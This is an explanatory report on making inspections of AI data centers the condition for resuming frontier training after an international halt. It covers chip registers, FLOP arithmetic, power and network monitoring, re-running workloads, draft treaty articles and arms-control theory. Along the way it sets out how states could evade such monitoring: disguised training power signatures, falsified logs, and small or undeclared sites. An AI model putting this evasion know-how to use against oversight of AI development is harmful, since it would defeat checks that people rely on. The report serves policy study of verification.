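# Data-center inspections as the condition for resuming frontier AI training

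## What would it mean to inspect before training resumes?

In AI policy, data-center inspection means letting outsiders into the buildings that house AI computers to check what the machines are doing. In one version, governments first agree to a halt (also called a pause or moratorium) to frontier training, which is the training of AI models at or near the largest scale and highest capability yet reached. A state may later resume training above the agreed scale only if it admits inspectors to its data centers.

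Governments want inspectors because they don't trust each other. A government might be willing to stop training if its rivals stopped too, but still refuse because it fears being the only one to keep its word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who can't rely on each other both end up worse off. The paper proposes verification, meaning any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. It calls the state being inspected the Prover, because that state has to show it is keeping the agreement, and the state inspecting it the Verifier. In a halt that bound several AI powers, each would be both Prover and Verifier.

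As of early December 2026, no halt to frontier AI training is in force, and no government has publicly offered to open its data centers to foreign inspectors in return for permission to train. On 6 December, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and he rated the chances of China joining as "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported, but no plan for inspections.

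In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked members of the United Nations to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This is the closest thing to an offer of a verifier, but it only asks states to consider one, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Researchers have gone further and drafted agreements for a halt.

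### What goes on inside an AI data center

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, which a program combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that a visitor could carry in a pocket.

Training sets the model's weights. The computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across trillions of fragments of text and large numbers of practice tasks. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the finished model answers requests. Most of an inspector's difficulties arise because training and inference can run on the same chips.

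Frontier training needs a cluster, a large group of AI chips with connections fast enough for them to work as one machine. The connections must be fast because the chips constantly share their adjustments to the model. A job that runs on a cluster is called a workload. Training a model is one workload and answering the public's questions is another, and an operator can switch between them with a software command, without rewiring the cluster. Clusters also keep logs, which are automatic records of what ran, when and for whom. Operators use them for billing and tracing faults. An inspector would want to read them too, but the inspected party controls the software that writes them, so logs are weak evidence unless something independent backs them up.

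The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and the total for a run says how much calculation went into the model. A common rule of thumb puts that total at six operations for every weight and every fragment of text:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × fragments of text

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would finish the training in about ten weeks.

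With the same arithmetic, inspectors can calculate the largest run a site could have hidden since their last visit, which is the known number of chips times their peak speed times the seconds elapsed. A thousand H100s running at peak speed for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, around a fiftieth of the run above. An inspector who was sure of the chip count could therefore rule out a run as large as the one above at that site in that month without reading any logs.

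Two of Harack and colleagues' assumptions weaken this ceiling. The first, which is deliberately pessimistic, is that developers will be able to spread one training run over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Sites with only a thousand chips each could then together carry out a forbidden run, so inspectors would need to watch small sites as well as large ones. The second is that methods may improve fast, so that the same amount of computation yields a much more capable model. A FLOP limit that seemed cautious at the start of a halt could then be far too generous by the end.

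### Checking that nothing is running, and checking what is

Policing a halt and policing resumed training are separate jobs, and the second requires inspectors to see more.

During a halt, inspectors have to confirm that no large training runs are under way. If the agreement shut down every large cluster, they could do this mostly with electricity meters and seals on the doors. But a full shutdown would also cut off everyone who uses AI services, so governments would more plausibly agree to a halt that let inference continue. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a cluster that is answering users' questions from one that is training a model. This is awkward, but any training above the limit breaks the agreement, so inspectors don't need to learn what the model is for, what data went into it or how well it performs.

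Inspectors would also have to worry about undeclared data centers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons, faces the same problem with secret nuclear sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency works. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors visit those sites to take measurements, compare the layout with the declared one and maintain surveillance. To find secret sites, the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services and its own limited information, and it investigates once it has a suspect location.

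The older system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the rules as a result. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger rules. The lesson for a halt in AI training seems to be that inspectors could find full compliance at every listed data center and still learn nothing about unlisted ones.

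Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy for nuclear inspectors to track because they are rare and give off radiation. AI inspectors would lack that advantage, since AI chips give off heat like any other computer. Large clusters do need a great deal of electricity, and Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence work can give a rival a rough picture of a country's investment in chips and power. They do not think such methods can reliably show what the chips are calculating, so they put their hopes in verification that the inspected state takes part in.

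After resumption, training is legal again, so inspectors who find a training run have to establish whether it is of the permitted kind. How they do this depends on the rule. Baker gives two examples of rules that states might adopt. One would require a developer to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattack reached a set level on an agreed test, so somebody would have to test the unfinished model. The other would require developers to use certain training methods on models meant for autonomous weapons, to reduce unintended behavior. Checking this rule means confirming how the developer trained the model, which brings the inspector close to the code and the data, the things companies and armed forces most want to keep secret.

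Arms inspectors have little experience with judgments like these. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that existing arms control relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable can yet detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Methods for working out how a model operates from its weights are not mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

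Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the narrower task of checking which rules a computation followed. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-center computation now, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built checking hardware inside data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides had verified and that could run tests without exposing secrets. The five-year estimate concerns equipment that nobody has installed at scale, and it assumes an effort that governments have not yet made. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers was still building such technology in August 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, likewise found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms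 vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

If inspection is a condition of restarting, states need the more intrusive kind of check on the first day of renewed training, but the tools for it are less developed. States could wait until the tools are ready, which might mean a long halt, or they could restart under rules based on simpler facts, such as the number of chips at a site and how long they ran.

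### Who would do the inspecting

Inspectors could be officials of the other party, staff of an organization that the agreement creates, or staff of an existing organization, and treaties have used all three.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes these inspections alongside the work of two international bodies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, was created along with the treaty it enforces, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and has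 about 100 inspectors. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and was given the job of checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, when that treaty opened for signature in 1968. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time. Institutional inspectors, who work for an international organization, were used 47.4% of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9% of the time in bilateral ones. The researchers' explanation is that two states can manage visits to each other, but hundreds of such pairings would be very hard to coordinate, and that a violator finds it harder to dismiss a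 neutral secretariat's findings as political.

These figures record what negotiators chose and do not show which choice caught more violations. Even among multilateral treaties, slightly less than half use institutional inspectors. Still, the pattern gives a reasonable first guess. Under a deal between the United States and China alone, each country's officials would probably inspect the other's data centers. A deal that covered every country with large clusters would more likely need an international staff.

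The IAEA is the most commonly cited precedent. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wants an IAEA-style international forum. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes IAEA inspection compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the agency's long record comes mostly from inspecting other countries.

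Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for creating a new organization similar to the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry, rather than adding AI to the IAEA's duties. It would mainly monitor indicators such as power use and chip exports, remotely and continuously, and would visit the largest facilities and any site with unusual data. The treaty record gives this some support, since inspectors from institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one treaty party to another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful patron.

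They name three limits on the comparison between arms control and AI. One is that AI hardware has both harmless and dangerous uses. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is evidence of a weapons program, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Nuclear inspections are closer to the AI case because inspectors have always dealt with material that can fuel a power station or a bomb, though they can at least measure how much there is by weighing it.

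Staffing is another limit. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspected companies would most want to hire the people best able to spot a disguised training run. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years.

Finally, AI capabilities change faster than chemical weapons do. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. If states wrote the rules for resumption at the start of a two-year halt, they would probably have to renegotiate some of them before anyone restarted a cluster.

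## What would inspectors need to see in a data center?

Inspectors could ask for different levels of access to a data center. At each level, they can answer a question that the previous level left open, but the inspected side usually has to reveal more of its secrets. From the lowest level to the highest, inspectors could study the site and its power supply from outside, for example with satellite photographs, count the chips, measure power and network traffic, read the logs, re-run a sample of past workloads, examine code and training data, and question staff and read their internal messages.

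### The site from outside

Larger data centers are easier to find from outside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

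The number of possible hiding places also rises steeply as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, gives an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The figure for large sites is probably too low, since it misses some corporate and Chinese facilities. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts could run about 7,000 chips and 0.1 megawatts about 70. A 0.1-megawatt site uses about as much power as a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, so power use alone does not reveal that it is a data center.

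Even at an obvious site, outside observers cannot see what happens inside the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. The heavy traffic between chips that marks a training run stays on the building's internal network, where outsiders cannot intercept it. Outside observation is therefore mostly useful for deciding which sites to inspect. The inspected side gives up very little by allowing it, because a rival with satellites can see most of this without permission.

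### A count of the chips

Inspectors can start by counting the computing operations (FLOP) used in each training run. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, have written the full text of a treaty to establish one. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because the weights of many powerful models are public and cannot be recalled.

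These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft describes a halt with no end date that might last for decades. The draft lets the treaty's technical body authorize particular activities above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, unless the United States or China vetoes them. States that wanted to resume frontier training could raise the limits and keep the inspection articles.

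Under Article V of the draft, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their owners. The country would hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they connect to each other, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction.

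Inspectors can check the register without new technology. They compare a random sample of chips' serial numbers with it, and cameras show whether chips arrive or leave between visits. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such inspections could be ready in less than a year. They expected the first inventory to be difficult, because millions of AI chips were already in use and they knew of no central record of them.

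From the register, a rival would learn exactly how much computing power a country has and which sites to target in a war. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The paper treats information about who owns which chips as much less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing.

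### Why counting is not enough at a large site

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 40% of an H100's peak, the chip count sets a minimum time for any run:

time for a run = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
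| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, instead of five. They assume that the chips achieve 50% of their peak speed and use a less precise number format, which doubles that peak. Either way, a cluster of 16 chips is so slow that an occasional visit would be enough, provided nobody links it to other clusters.

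Inspectors can learn almost nothing about whether a forbidden run took place by counting the chips at a 100,000-chip site. Between two monthly visits, the site could complete about a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would find the same chips in the same racks each time. The operator could also complete one such run in 29 days with 1,000 chips, or 1% of the site, while the other 99% served the public.

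The same arithmetic shows why records have to be continuous. If the cameras and meters at this site failed for seven hours, inspectors could no longer rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the hardware would look the same afterwards. Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record of a site "continuity of knowledge". To maintain it, the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world. An AI inspectorate would need similar monitoring at every large cluster, starting before the first permitted run.

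Article VII of the draft requires continuous on-site checks. The methods it lists include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared workloads. If the technical body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance about a cluster, the operator would have to switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues compare the arrangement to American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors. But those inspectors work for the American government, which makes them much easier to accept than foreign ones.

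### Six layers of checks

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

- Did the declared workloads run as the operator described them?
- Did those workloads obey the rules?
- Did the known clusters run anything else?
- Are there clusters that nobody declared?

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will presumably pick the weakest, so excellent evidence on three doesn't make up for a gap in the fourth.

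The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. One uses security features in the AI chips to keep trustworthy records of what each chip ran. Another uses network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A third uses sensors to measure power and other physical signs, and inspectors re-run part of the declared work to see whether it explains the readings. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

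The six layers provide redundancy. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it about 3% of the time. Real layers would probably do worse, because a government that planned to cheat would prepare for all of them together. But tampering with chips or sensors takes people, and each extra person might reveal it, so the layers that rely on people make the technical ones harder to defeat.

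The technical layers were not ready when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They thought existing chip security features were unlikely to withstand a determined state, and operators often cannot repair a flaw in a chip after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could go onto existing equipment, but precise monitoring might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The most thorough taps would also require changes to the hardware that connects the chips.

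### Power and network measurements

Power readings can help inspectors tell training from inference. During training, the chips calculate together, pause to share their results, and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the demands that AI places on power systems, describes training as a heavy load that can last for months, with sudden drops toward idle. Power use during inference varies more randomly because it depends on the public's requests.

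Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. When the operator was not disguising the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried hid the training in many five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs.

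In small-scale training, the method that best evaded detection also took 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. That would be a serious burden for a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not for a government with a large site. If the same increase applied at full scale, a seven-hour run on 100,000 chips would take roughly 13 to 25 hours.

These results all come from simulated power readings, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. The simulated training run also used 90% of the site's AI workload power. It is harder to say whether a facility meter could detect a run that used one percent of a site, which matters because of the 10²⁴ limit.

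Sensors closer to the chips provide more information. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

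This is encouraging, but the test used one chip running a small model. If every chip at a 100,000-chip site had its own probe and produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals before anyone investigated. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. The alarm sounded almost constantly when the recording left out a legitimate activity, and the monitor could miss prohibited training if the recording had included it. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, and they could test the monitor from time to time by running a training job themselves.

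Inspectors could limit what the chips can do instead of measuring the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A finished model can answer questions in text over a slow connection, but training across groups would be impractically slow. A single group would need about seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could check the connections by looking at the cables and installing cameras, without seeing any code. The limits might hinder services that handle images or video, and new training methods might get around them. They suit a halt better than a resumption, because permitted frontier training needs fast connections between groups.

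Power readings expose relatively little, mainly how busy a site is and when. Network taps can expose parts of the model and users' private requests, because the data passing between chips can include both.

### Logs and repeated workloads

Inspectors can use the operator's logs to interpret the measurements. They would ask the operator to declare every workload, then compare the total chip time those workloads used with the time available. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 of them. Inspectors would therefore have to match 99% of the chips' time to declared workloads before they could rule out such a run.

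A higher limit makes the bookkeeping much easier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 69 million chip-hours, nearly all that the site has in a month, so even rough accounts would be enough to rule it out. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to check uses of thousands of chips over several months. At that scale, 5,000 chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 16 times the draft agreement's limit. Their system might therefore work as intended and still miss smaller runs that the draft forbids.

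Logs also reveal who a company's customers are, how much they use its services and when it is preparing a new model.

Because the operator controls the logs, inspectors would want to test them by re-running some of the work. The operator would save the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose a random stretch between two saved versions, repeat the training on computers that both sides trusted, and check whether the resulting weights nearly matched. They could check inference by giving the declared model the same requests and comparing its answers with the originals. Small differences are normal, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how close a match should be.

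Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *f* of the declared work is false and inspectors re-run *n* randomly chosen pieces of equal size, their chance of choosing at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the declared work is false, inspectors who re-run 300 randomly chosen pieces have a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false declaration. Baker and colleagues don't assume this, and think inspectors would need further tests to catch results fabricated to pass the check.

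Re-running is much more intrusive than reading logs, because the trusted computers need the code, the data and the weights. Scher and Thiergart note that in a world where states need such agreements, this information might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Equipment that showed inspectors only a yes-or-no result would reduce this exposure, if both sides trusted it.

### Code and training data

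A successful re-run confirms that a workload took place, but someone still has to decide whether it was allowed. If the rules for resumed training cover methods, that decision requires examining the code and data.

Under Article IV of the draft agreement, a country would submit all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the run's size before starting any run above 10²² FLOP. Officials would study the material under supervision, at the facility or through an approved secure system. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and they could not remove data or storage devices. The treaty's technical body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and could pause the run if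 the model showed worrying abilities.

Reviewing the training code gives inspectors direct evidence of how a developer intends to train a model. They would still need logs and measurements to confirm that the approved code is what ran, and separate tests to learn what the finished model could do.

In exchange, the developer would show a rival government nearly everything that makes its model valuable and give that government a veto. Because 100,000 chips pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes, a company with a site that size would need Chinese and American signatures for many ordinary experiments as well as its flagship models.

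### Staff and internal messages

People can reveal things that instruments at a declared site would miss, such as a second site or an order to falsify the logs. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start soon because they need no new equipment. But nobody knows how often they would expose a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such a team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

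The draft agreement includes these methods too. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present, and could place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Article X would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped a person from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

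Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development, but they argue that states can often make up for immature technology by letting inspectors see more. In 2024, for example, chips that reliably reported their own location were at least two years away, but inspectors could already visit a data center and count its chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chips that could support remote monitoring, and expected them to take another two to five years. A state that wanted to resume training before then would have to reveal more of its secrets to inspectors.

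The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes an extreme form of this trade, called Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access to laboratories and data centers, and could question employees about their work. They would also have read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use.

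The argument for the design is that companies already collect most of what inspectors need. They keep logs of experiments and jobs, and according to the commentary, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search this material for signs of a violation. The added context would let them enforce rules that a power meter can't check, such as a limit on how long AI systems may do research without supervision, or a ban on training that improves certain skills.

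Of the three designs, only Whole-Lab Inspection was meant to work without new technology and cover detailed rules from the start. But nobody has tried it between rival states, and it relies on records from the inspected company's own systems. A government could also order a trusted group to work away from the inspected company. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country declared, and checking satellite images and electricity use.

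Those comparisons would have to be very accurate. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023 alone. One percent of that is about 40,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours if they were as fast as H100s. The inspected companies would also have to open almost all their work to a rival state's officials. The commentary responds that determined states can steal most of that work anyway.

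When a tip or a discrepancy points to an undeclared site, inspectors need the right to go there. Article X of the draft agreement would allow up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search anyone who left. A site with 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so inspectors would look for chips and records and would have little chance of catching a run in progress.

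Inspectors might not get into a data center at all, because a challenge inspection would need the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory.

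## Why do states refuse inspections?

Governments sometimes refuse inspections to hide a violation. But a government that is keeping an agreement may also refuse, because inspectors who come to check one thing can learn about others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem, which they call the transparency-security trade-off, is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

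### A model of the trade-off

Their mathematical model has two players, a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent it. They dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. In each round, the rival either starts a conflict, which can be anything from an arms race to an invasion, or offers a split. The other state then decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. Arming costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, the state can demand a better split from then on.

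After each round, the rival receives a signal. If the other state tried to arm, the signal reveals this with some probability, which is higher when monitors are present. There are no false alarms about a state that has complied. But monitors may also learn things that would help the rival in a conflict, such as where the state's defenses are weak.

Arming and conflict are both wasteful, so the two states could always gain something from a deal. For a deal with inspections to last, it has to meet two conditions:

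- **Transparency.** Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state does better by complying.
- **Security.** Inspectors must not learn so much that their own government does better by breaking the deal and using the information.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose the two states have 100 points to share if neither arms. In an arms race each gets 40, and they waste the other 20 on weapons. An inspected state that cheats successfully gets 80, and one that inspectors catch gets 20. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth on average

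80 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p*

The inspected state needs at least this much from a deal, and at least the 40 points it could get by expelling the inspectors and returning to the arms race. The inspecting state needs at least as much as it could gain by breaking the deal, which is 40 points without inspections. With the most thorough inspections, this minimum rises to 48 if they expose few secrets and 76 if they expose many. A deal is possible when the two states' minimums add up to 100 or less.

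| Chance of catching cheating | Inspected state needs | Inspecting state needs (few secrets exposed) | Total | Inspecting state needs (many secrets exposed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 25% | 65 | 42 | 107 | 49 | 114 |
| 50% | 50 | 44 | 94 | 58 | 108 |
| 75% | 40 | 46 | 86 | 67 | 107 |
| 100% | 40 | 48 | 88 | 76 | 116 |

A deal is possible if inspections expose few secrets and have at least about a 40% chance of catching cheating. If they expose many secrets, no level of inspection works, because lighter inspections make cheating too tempting and heavier ones give the inspecting state too much to exploit. Even at the best detection chance, about 67%, the total is 104, which is above the limit of 100.

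In the full model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. They could give inspectors more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and the inspections would never have to be perfect. States can also make a deal without any inspections if spies and satellites detect violations well enough.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else is at the inspected site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants, but to check the weapons ban they might have to search many military bases, because weapons work is quick, small in scale and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both sides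 would have to trust that it was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it.

### How well the history fits

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three cases. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. Many American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

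Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so states could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to military ones. Britain resisted inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run low. The head of its navy feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee against German attack.

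The third case is the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Most later agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

Officials in several countries said in private that they feared what inspectors would see, so these records are good evidence of motive but weaker evidence of how often that fear decided the outcome. Nobody can measure the trade-off directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer its severity from what officials said during talks whose results are known. The arms races in their three cases make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

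The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, then agreed on similar limits in the 1970s without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to the arrival of spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads. Military missiles later moved into underground silos, which made them easy to tell apart from space rockets.

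### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect the chances of controlling it. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other, which they call integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is everywhere, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets. They apply both tests to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time:

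| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, with several ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

Anti-satellite weapons, on which three rounds of talks failed, show why a state might refuse inspections. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban on these weapons would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

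Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI, which other states can observe, instead of what they possess. But only five of their cases are in the dead zone, and they left out technologies that can only be components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Their forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation. It also concerns military uses of AI, while a halt would cover all training above a set size.

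For the first test, inspectors enforcing a halt would only need to distinguish training from inference, regardless of whether the model was meant for an army or a hospital. Power meters may help with that. Data centers would do worse on this test after training resumed if the rules allowed some training methods and banned others, because the difference would be in the code.

Inspections are a problem whether data centers mix civilian and military work or keep them separate. A single cluster may serve paying customers, analyze intelligence and support military programs. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Governments could reduce the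 exposure by keeping that work out of the clusters they use for frontier training, but rivals would then want to know what was running at the other sites.

States accept less intrusive checks more easily. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found that the level of verification in past treaties rose only partly with the danger of the weapon. It concluded that adding more kinds of checks for AI would be more feasible than making inspections more intrusive.

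### Three inspections or seven

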